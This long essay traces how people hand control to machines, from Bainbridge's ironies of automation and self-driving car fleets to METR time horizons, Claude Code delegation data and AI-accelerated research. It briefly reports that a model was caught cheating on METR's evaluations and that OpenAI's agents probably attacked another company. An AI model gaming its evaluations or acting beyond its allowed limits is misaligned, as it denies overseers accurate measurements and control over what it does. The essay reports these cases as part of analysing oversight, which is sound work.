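When a machine takes over a task, the operator has less to do, but what remains may be harder. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, often including emergencies. Operators also lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and she has to take over when something has gone wrong.

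An operator who takes over an automated plant in an emergency will also know less about its state than one who has been running it by hand. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, and an emergency allows no time for that. Even a highly motivated person cannot pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can signal a problem, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can even hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

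The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. She called this checking "an impossible task". The operators at Yokkaichi were in roughly this position when they phoned to ask about stopping the program, because a strange valve movement could have been either a mistake or an improvement. Staff at the plant say they can always stop the AI and go back to normal operation, which for those two valves used to mean working them by hand. The operators will get worse at that unless they practise. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator where that was impractical. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they give operators the least real practice.

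Later research mostly supports her. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2017), who had worked for the American agency that investigates transport accidents, argued that accidents since 1983 showed the same problems. He also cited an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which people controlling a system by hand detected failures better than people monitoring an automatic one. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 studies. According to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, they found that more automation meant less work and better routine performance, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

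Few of the 18 studies involved professionals doing complex work, so Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find the effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the effect properly. One null result cannot overturn the 18 studies, but experiments on simpler tasks are a poor guide to trained nuclear operators, so the question is still open for them.

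A natural remedy is to show operators more of what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped when machines controlled individual components. They could not repeat the result with automation that carried out procedures, which is closer to what AI agents do.

Automation can reduce accidents overall even if the lumberjack effect is strong. Suppose a plant has 100 disturbances a year and a practised operator mishandles 2 per cent of them, causing two accidents a year. An automatic system then handles all but one disturbance in 200, leaving the operator one every two years. If she is now so out of practice that she mishandles 40 per cent of these, the plant has one accident every five years. Accidents are a tenth as frequent as before, although she is 20 times as likely to mishandle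 each disturbance she faces. The benefit is smaller if the disturbances left to her are also the most dangerous ones, as Bainbridge's argument suggests they often will be.

### Five million robots

Most industrial robots have simpler jobs than running a distillation column. The international standard defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of movement (quoted in International Federation of Robotics, *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application*, 2026). According to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, about 59 per cent of new industrial robots handle parts or tend other machines, and another 16 per cent weld or solder.

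The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that 5 million robots were in use in factories in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China, and the federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. But the number of robots is a poor measure of agency, because a robot that repeats the same weld whether or not there is a car in front of it has very little agency.

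Some factories, called "lights-out" plants, run for long periods with nobody inside. Press reports in the early 2000s described a plant owned by the Japanese company FANUC where robots built other robots for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. The plant needed no operators during those periods, but human managers still decided which robots to build and when to stop.

AI agents could also take over some of the managers' work. fairp.pl's *Global Industrial Robot Market Reaches Record $16.7 Billion* reports the federation's view that AI, including AI that plans and acts, is playing a growing part in robotics by making decisions and predicting when machines will need maintenance. The federation is a trade association describing its own industry, and a list of trends is weak evidence of how much control plants have handed over. If an agent decided when to stop a production line for repairs,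 or which order to fill first, it would be working near the top of the stack of controllers, where people have usually made the decisions.

### Can autonomy grow without agency?

From the first PID loops to unattended factories, machines have run for longer periods with less supervision, while people have continued to choose the products, rewards and limits. This is good evidence that machines do not develop their own goals merely because people leave them alone. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people are less careful, because Yokogawa's and Google's engineers gave their systems a short list of permitted actions and a way to switch them off. A plant without these precautions might have had different results.

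Arguably, people have also been setting fewer of the goals all along. One winter, Google's cooling system began to produce colder water than normal because this reduced the energy needed for cooling. Nobody had told it to do this. The system set that target itself, and the equipment below it then had to meet it. People had once chosen many such numbers, but now they chose only what to minimise and which limits to respect. If the same thing happened higher up, managers might tell a program only to run the plant at a profit and let it decide whether to make butadiene at all. It would be hard to name the step at which people stopped setting the goals.

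Changing the system's objective could show whether an intermediate target is more than a means. Suppose Google had retrained the system to save water instead of electricity. If it stopped chilling the water once this no longer helped, chilling it was only a means to a goal that people had set. If it kept chilling the water at the expense of the new objective, it would have at least a habit of its own, and perhaps a goal. Luo and colleagues' design makes the second outcome unlikely, because their system recalculates every setting from its predictions every five minutes and has no standing plan.

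That answers the worry about independent goals, but agency can still increase, because a system can be an agent while pursuing somebody else's goal. The cooling system pursues one goal in different ways depending on the weather, much like Bennett's animal that gets food in many ways, and it learns when the effects of its actions change. It therefore has more agency and more autonomy than a PID loop. Its agency is narrow, since a program with 12 settings on a chiller plant cannot spend money, recruit help or persuade an operator not to switch it off. An AI agent with a computer and an internet connection is not limited to such a short list of actions, and it can set itself intermediate targets that no engineer thought to allow or forbid.

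## What do self-driving vehicles show about handing control to machines?

A self-driving car can also take only a few actions, mainly steering, accelerating, braking and signaling. But it acts among people who never agreed to work with it, and a mistake can kill someone within seconds. The companies that build these cars have had to decide when to stop asking a person to watch the road.

### Six levels and one large step

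Most companies and regulators classify driving automation by the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a society of vehicle engineers.

| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
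| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver, with help on one of the two | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System, in some conditions | System | Driver, when asked |
| 4 | High driving automation | System, in some areas or conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System, everywhere | System | System |

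Driving software improves gradually, but the duty to watch the road passes from driver to system all at once, between Levels 2 and 3. Suppose a company's software needs a correction every 10 miles at first, then every 1,000, then every 50,000. The car stays at Level 2 throughout if the company tells drivers to keep watching, even though someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would eventually go about four years between corrections. If the company then tells drivers they may stop watching, the car moves to Level 3 or 4 without any change in its software.

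In September 2026, Tesla's two-seat Cybercab was on the road at two levels of automation. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of American crash data, reports eight Cybercab crashes in the model's first two months of public service. Four involved driverless taxis in Austin, operating at Level 4. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and supervising drivers, in states that had not licensed the driverless service.

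### The seconds after a warning

At Level 3, a driver may look away but has to take over when the system signals. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers do this. On average, drivers first acted about 2.7 seconds after the signal, and a car at 70 miles an hour covers 85 metres in that time. Drivers holding a phone were slower.

Some drivers need far longer than average to take over. In 2017 Eriksson and Stanton put 26 people in a simulator and asked them to take over when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and the slowest driver's car would have travelled 800 metres in that time. Drivers can also take the controls before they can steer well. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. People in a simulator know that nobody will get hurt, so drivers on real roads may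 be faster or slower, but they cannot be relied on to take over within two seconds.

The driver also needs a warning. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, reviewed crashes in which glare or dust had impaired the cameras of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name. The system either did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until just before the crash. In July NHTSA (2026) asked Tesla for more information on whether drivers get enough time to respond. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars.

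### Assistance by degrees, or no driver at all

Google, whose self-driving project became the company Waymo, gave up on supervised driving after a trial with its own employees. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had filmed the employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. He said it was hard for them to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Most of the takeover studies came after Google's decision, but they support it.

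Waymo therefore went straight to cars with no driver. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The company took over all responsibility for driving at once, but it expanded the service gradually, starting in one area and then adding cities and, in 2025, freeways.

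Tesla has taken the other route, giving its software more of the driving over the years while keeping the owner responsible. This has put its system in far more cars than Waymo's, but it relies on owners to keep watching software that rarely requires them to intervene. An NBC News investigation, which Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật* summarises, found dozens of videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. Some owners had used a folded banknote to cover the camera that monitors them. The videos do not show how common either behaviour is. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a more serious case on 13 October 2026, when a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators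 had not confirmed that the system was on.

Even Tesla's gradual route has led to the same large step. The company started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). On 3 September 2026 it began carrying passengers in Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit the same day of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Some of Tesla's other taxis still carried monitors in October, The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026) reports.

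It is too early to say how safe Tesla's taxis are. The news site Electrek estimated, as reported by TechSpot, that they had nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. Human drivers have about one every 200,000 miles, including an estimate of unreported crashes. With only nine crashes, Tesla's true rate could easily be anywhere from one in 29,000 miles to one in 122,000. The comparison makes Tesla look worse because taxi operators must report small bumps that other drivers often don't, but the monitors may also have prevented crashes that would have raised Tesla's rate. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) found only two incidents in a later federal filing, both caused by a human driver hitting a stopped or parked Tesla, though one month is a very short record.

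### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's record is much longer. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer causing any injury. That works out to about three serious crashes instead of 58, and about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024.

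Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but outsiders can check much of its work. It takes data on its own crashes from reports that federal rules require it to file and data on human crashes from police records, and it publishes a list of the reports it used. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has also been peer reviewed. One adjustment favours Waymo, because it raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction is still about 74 per cent, compared with 82 per cent with it.

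The figures are less informative about deaths, because American drivers have roughly one fatal accident every 80 million miles, so one would expect only three or four in the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have had some of their worst trouble. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard" to public safety. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that similar incidents in May had already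 led to a pause and corrective measures. Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

School buses are another unsolved problem. American drivers must stop for a bus that is letting children on or off, but Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and drove on too early. The company updated its software in November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the known violations happened after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 collision near a school in Santa Monica with a child, who had minor injuries.

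A low average crash rate is compatible with all of this. Waymo's cars are very good at the situations that cause most injuries, such as crossings, where they have had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles, but they still make mistakes that few people would make. Raw crash counts do not help to settle the matter. Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), but it runs by far the largest driverless service. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

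### Advice from Michigan

Driverless cars still get help from people. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). They answer questions and offer advice, but Waymo told Congress that they do not drive the cars (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Some could move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour, but had done so only in training. The cars can reject the assistants' suggestions (Interaksyon, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

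The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped correctly for a school bus with flashing red lights. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus, and nobody crashed.

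This is almost the reverse of Licklider's partnership, since the software framed the question and the person gave a one-word answer. The car had been right to stop, so involving a human made the outcome worse. The case also shows why we learn little about who is in control from counting remote staff, since an assistant who answers one question an hour could still decide what happens at the most dangerous moment of the trip.

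Outsiders know little about how often this happens. After questioning Waymo, Tesla and five other companies about their remote staff, the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained of "a stunning lack of transparency" and found that safety practices varied widely.

### Jams that nobody causes

Each driver also responds to the car in front and so influences the car behind, which makes traffic a collective of people and, increasingly, machines. In 2008 Sugiyama and colleagues showed that this coupling can create a traffic jam by itself. They put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round, with no junctions, roadworks or slow lorries, and asked the drivers to keep a safe distance and a speed of about 30 kilometres an hour. The cars flowed freely at first, but small differences in speed grew until some cars had to stop. The jam then moved backwards round the track at about 20 kilometres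 an hour, as jams on real motorways do.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one driver slows slightly, and each driver behind slows by 5 per cent more than the car in front. By the time the dip in speed has gone round all 22 cars, it has grown by a factor of 1.05²², or about 2.9, and it keeps growing with each circuit until cars stop. If one car instead slows by only a fifth as much as the car in front, the factor for a full circuit is 0.2 × 1.05²¹, or about 0.56, so the dip fades away. On a long road, one such car in every 33 would be enough to make the dip fade.

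Stern and colleagues tried this with real vehicles in a study published in 2018. On a 260-metre track with more than 20 cars, stop-and-go waves appeared as before. The researchers then had one automated car hold a steady speed close to the average, leaving a gap in front that absorbed the waves. In the most successful run, hard braking almost disappeared and the cars used about 40 per cent less fuel. A trained human driver following a similar rule also calmed the traffic, so the benefit came from the rule and did not require a machine.

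The largest test took place in November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities, carmakers and public agencies, sent 100 cars into the morning rush hour. A central program suggested speeds based on the traffic ahead, and software in each car adjusted the cruise control while a person steered. Hundreds of roadside cameras recorded the surrounding traffic. In a preliminary analysis, drivers close behind the test cars varied their speed less and used less fuel. This evidence is weaker than the track results because traffic differs from one morning to the next, and nobody could rerun the same morning without the test cars.

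A traffic jam keeps its shape while cars join at the back and leave at the front, much as a living cell keeps its shape while its material changes. But nothing in the jam works to preserve it, and one steady driver can end it. The smooth traffic on Interstate 24 did serve a goal, but the engineers chose that goal and built it into the software. The same 100 cars would have made the jams worse if the engineers had programmed them with the opposite rule.

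### When the whole fleet stops

Vehicles in a fleet are also connected by running the same software. If 3,000 people each have a 1 per cent chance of misreading a new kind of road sign, about 30 of them will misread it. If 3,000 cars run one program that has a 1 per cent chance of misreading it, the average number of mistakes is also 30, but either all the cars misread the sign or none do. Real cars see a sign from different angles and in different light, so their errors are less uniform. Still, the three cars that entered the same construction zone near Burlingame are an example of a shared error.

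Shared software also allows faults to be repaired faster than any authority could retrain the same number of human drivers. NHTSA (2026) recorded a recall of 3,791 Waymo driving systems that might slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. Every affected car had an interim update before Waymo filed its recall report.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. Waymo later said its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go. So many requests came at once that the answers were late, and the waiting cars made the congestion worse.

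To see how such a queue can build up, suppose 70 assistants take 30 seconds to answer each question, and each car in the affected area drives for two minutes between questions. The assistants can keep up with about 350 cars, of which 280 are moving at any time. If there are 600 cars, still only about 280 can be moving, and the other 320 stand still, most of them waiting for an assistant. Each car beyond about 350 makes the queue longer.

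Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution in the early days of its service and would adapt the rule to the service's current size. The rule made each car safer, but it also helped to stop part of the fleet. Nobody intended this, and testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed it.

### Are self-driving cars early machine agents?

People sometimes present self-driving cars as precursors of independent machine agents. These cars meet the conditions of agency better than a thermostat does. A car has a fairly clear boundary, although it depends on maps and remote staff outside it. Its own software starts each manoeuvre. It can also reach a destination in many ways, since it can change lane, wait or take another street when one is blocked. Like Bennett's hunting animal, it is easier to predict from its goal than from any single movement.

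Whether a self-driving system would pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test again depends on where we draw its boundary. If a car's brakes became weaker, its software could respond only in ways it had already learned. The company could retrain the software for weaker brakes, so the fleet and its engineers together adapt more than a single car does. Even this larger system can be slow to adapt, as the school buses show.

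The car's goals, however, come from people. An earlier edition of the standard, by SAE International (2016), excludes deciding "whether, when and where to travel" from the driving task. A human taxi driver also goes where her passengers ask, but she can refuse a fare, go home early or look for another job. A Waymo car has no such aims. It may choose thousands of manoeuvres in a day, but it does not choose its trips. These cars have driven 271 million miles without a driver, which takes a great deal of autonomy, but there is no sign that they have developed new goals.

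Sharing software does not give a fleet a common goal either. Three thousand houses with the same model of thermostat do not form one large agent with the goal of keeping the city warm. A taxi fleet comes closer, because a central program can send cars to where customers are waiting, but the program does this for the company. As with the housing officer and her assistant, the fleet would have a goal of its own only if that goal persisted after the company changed its instructions.

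Handing control to AI agents that work on computers is likely to cause the same practical problems as handing it to self-driving vehicles. People stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails, whether it is driving or writing code. Thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake on the same day. If every copy asks a person for permission when something unusual happens, there may be too few people to answer.

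Other features of driving do not carry over to AI agents. A supervisor can often read an agent's work before it takes effect, while a driver may have two seconds to react. But a car in trouble can usually pull over, while an agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new system may have no equally safe place to stop. An agent's mistakes are also harder to count, because there is no obvious equivalent of crashes per million miles. Unlike a car, an agent is not limited to a few kinds of action.

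## How quickly are people handing decisions to AI agents?

A programmer who uses an AI agent to fix a bug can approve each command before it runs, or she can turn approval off. The agent is equally capable in both cases, but she delegates more to it in the second. Delegation here means how much she lets the agent decide or do without her approving each step. Ability and delegation can grow at different speeds, so we have to measure them separately.

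### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of ability is the time horizon. It comes from METR, the organisation that timed experienced programmers with and without AI. METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and hires skilled people to do most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this curve as logistic, and we can write it as

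P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which this chance is one half, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task an agent can do, not how long it can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. Success also varies more between tasks than the curve suggests. Of the tasks close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the human times had little or no background in the project, so the horizon is closer to what a new employee could do than to what an experienced one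 could.

METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon of a model released the following month.

| Model | Release | Horizon at 50% success | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
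| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR estimated in January that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of this apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

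In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set took a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Once an agent can do nearly all the hardest tasks, the results no longer show where its limit lies.

Cheating made time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model trying to cheat more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. According to R&D World, Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust.

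METR has since added longer tasks, and published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to a summary by the news site The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, agents would be doing month-long tasks about seven and a half months later.

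The trend applies to work that a program can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had still improved on this task within a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening, because at an 80 per cent success rate OpenAI's horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. His evidence covers only four months at one company, but METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The time horizon is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what an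 agent could do in an ordinary office.

### What users let an agent do

The most detailed evidence about permission concerns Claude Code, an agent Anthropic sells to programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used a tool designed to protect users' privacy to analyse how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user.

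The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth even when new models came out. If ability alone had driven it, each release should have caused a jump, so Anthropic suggested that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

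From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic guessed that many people had also returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* adds that the length of these turns recovered when Opus 4.6 came out. This is only one episode, but it suggests that new models may matter more than the smooth autumn rise implied.

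People with more experience of Claude Code gave it more freedom. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. But a typical session has about four turns, so if interruptions were independent, experienced users would still leave about 69 per cent of sessions uninterrupted, compared with about 81 per cent for new users.

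The comparison between new and experienced users may overstate how much any one person changed. Somebody who uses an agent 750 times probably liked it from the start, while people who distrusted it may have stopped using it. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting that turns this off.

Claude Code also limited its own autonomy, stopping to ask a question on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases). Anthropic trains it to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so the length of a turn depends partly on that training as well as on the user's trust.

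The researchers also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of these actions, and only 0.8 per cent, such as sending an email to a customer, seemed irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex, where approving every step is least practical. Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

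The 45-minute turns measure the agent's working time, while the five-hour horizon of Opus 4.5, the leading Claude model at the time, measures how long a person would take. If the agent worked five times as fast as a person, it would finish a five-hour task in an hour, not much longer than the longest turns. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that people were using a small fraction of the model's ability. The short median doesn't show distrust either, because most requests may have been small.

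### People choose what, agents choose how

We can't tell from the length of a turn which decisions people gave up. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the important decisions, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It classed decisions as planning if they were about what to do or what would count as finished, and as execution if they were about which files to change or which commands to run.

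On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Claude took about ten actions per instruction, and about 16 when it made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

This is close to the partnership Licklider wanted, except that people in his scheme set all the goals, while Claude already makes about 30 per cent of the planning decisions. Some of these decisions are probably minor, such as trying one repair before another. Others may set intermediate targets that no person chose, like the colder water that Google's cooling system produced one winter. A single average cannot distinguish the two kinds or show whether the agent's share is growing.

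People who knew more about a task delegated more of it. In sessions that the model rated as expert, each instruction led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Experts also succeeded more often. By the strictest measure, which required evidence such as a passed test, novices succeeded in 15 per cent of sessions, while people at intermediate level and above succeeded in 28 to 33 per cent. So heavy delegation need not mean that people have stopped understanding the work. For example, an accountant who knows exactly what a script must do can leave more of the coding to the agent.

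The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person is there to type the next instruction. Anthropic acknowledges that a substantial share of use happens with no person present. If people delegate more in those cases, the study's averages understate how much they delegate overall.

### When Claude "leads" the research

Inside Anthropic, delegation seems to have grown much faster. In September 2026 the company published an index of how far AI had automated the company's research and development. By this index, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings, as the company acknowledged. Those models may miss mistakes that they would make themselves.

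An index of this kind can also rise faster than the delegation it measures. Suppose Claude's share of the decisions on a set of projects is spread evenly between 30 and 50 per cent, and then grows by 15 percentage points on each project. If the index counts Claude as leading a project once it makes more than half the decisions, the share of projects it leads rises from zero to three-quarters.

Two figures are also too few to determine a trend. If the share kept rising by 25 points every six months, it would reach 90 per cent around the end of 2027, but an S-shaped curve through the same two points would reach it in early 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

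METR, an organization outside Anthropic, gives a more cautious account of how much Claude does alone. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company, from August to October 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. They heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though they saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

### Has the acceleration become self-sustaining?

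If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, companies may hand over still more of that research to it. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are based on this loop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at whether the loop has started. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

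Estimates of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models depend on the data used. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the old pace, but other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, compared with twice its old pace with it.

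Anthropic's own earlier estimates were lower. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

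Employees' impressions are a poor way to settle the question. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and its wording. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Better evidence exists, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions because the details could help others go faster, but accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check.

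Even a reliable factor of two would not show that the loop sustains itself. Suppose better models raise the pace of research from 1 to 2, the models this produces add another 0.5, the next add 0.25, and so on. The pace approaches 3 and stays there. The loop would sustain itself only if each gain led to another at least as large. In September, Chan and colleagues thought current gains were too small to start such a process. METR's later figures make that judgement less certain, but they measure the size of the gain so far, not whether each gain is at least as large as the last. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

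### Taking permission back

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their agents less freedom in 2026. After OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked another company in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

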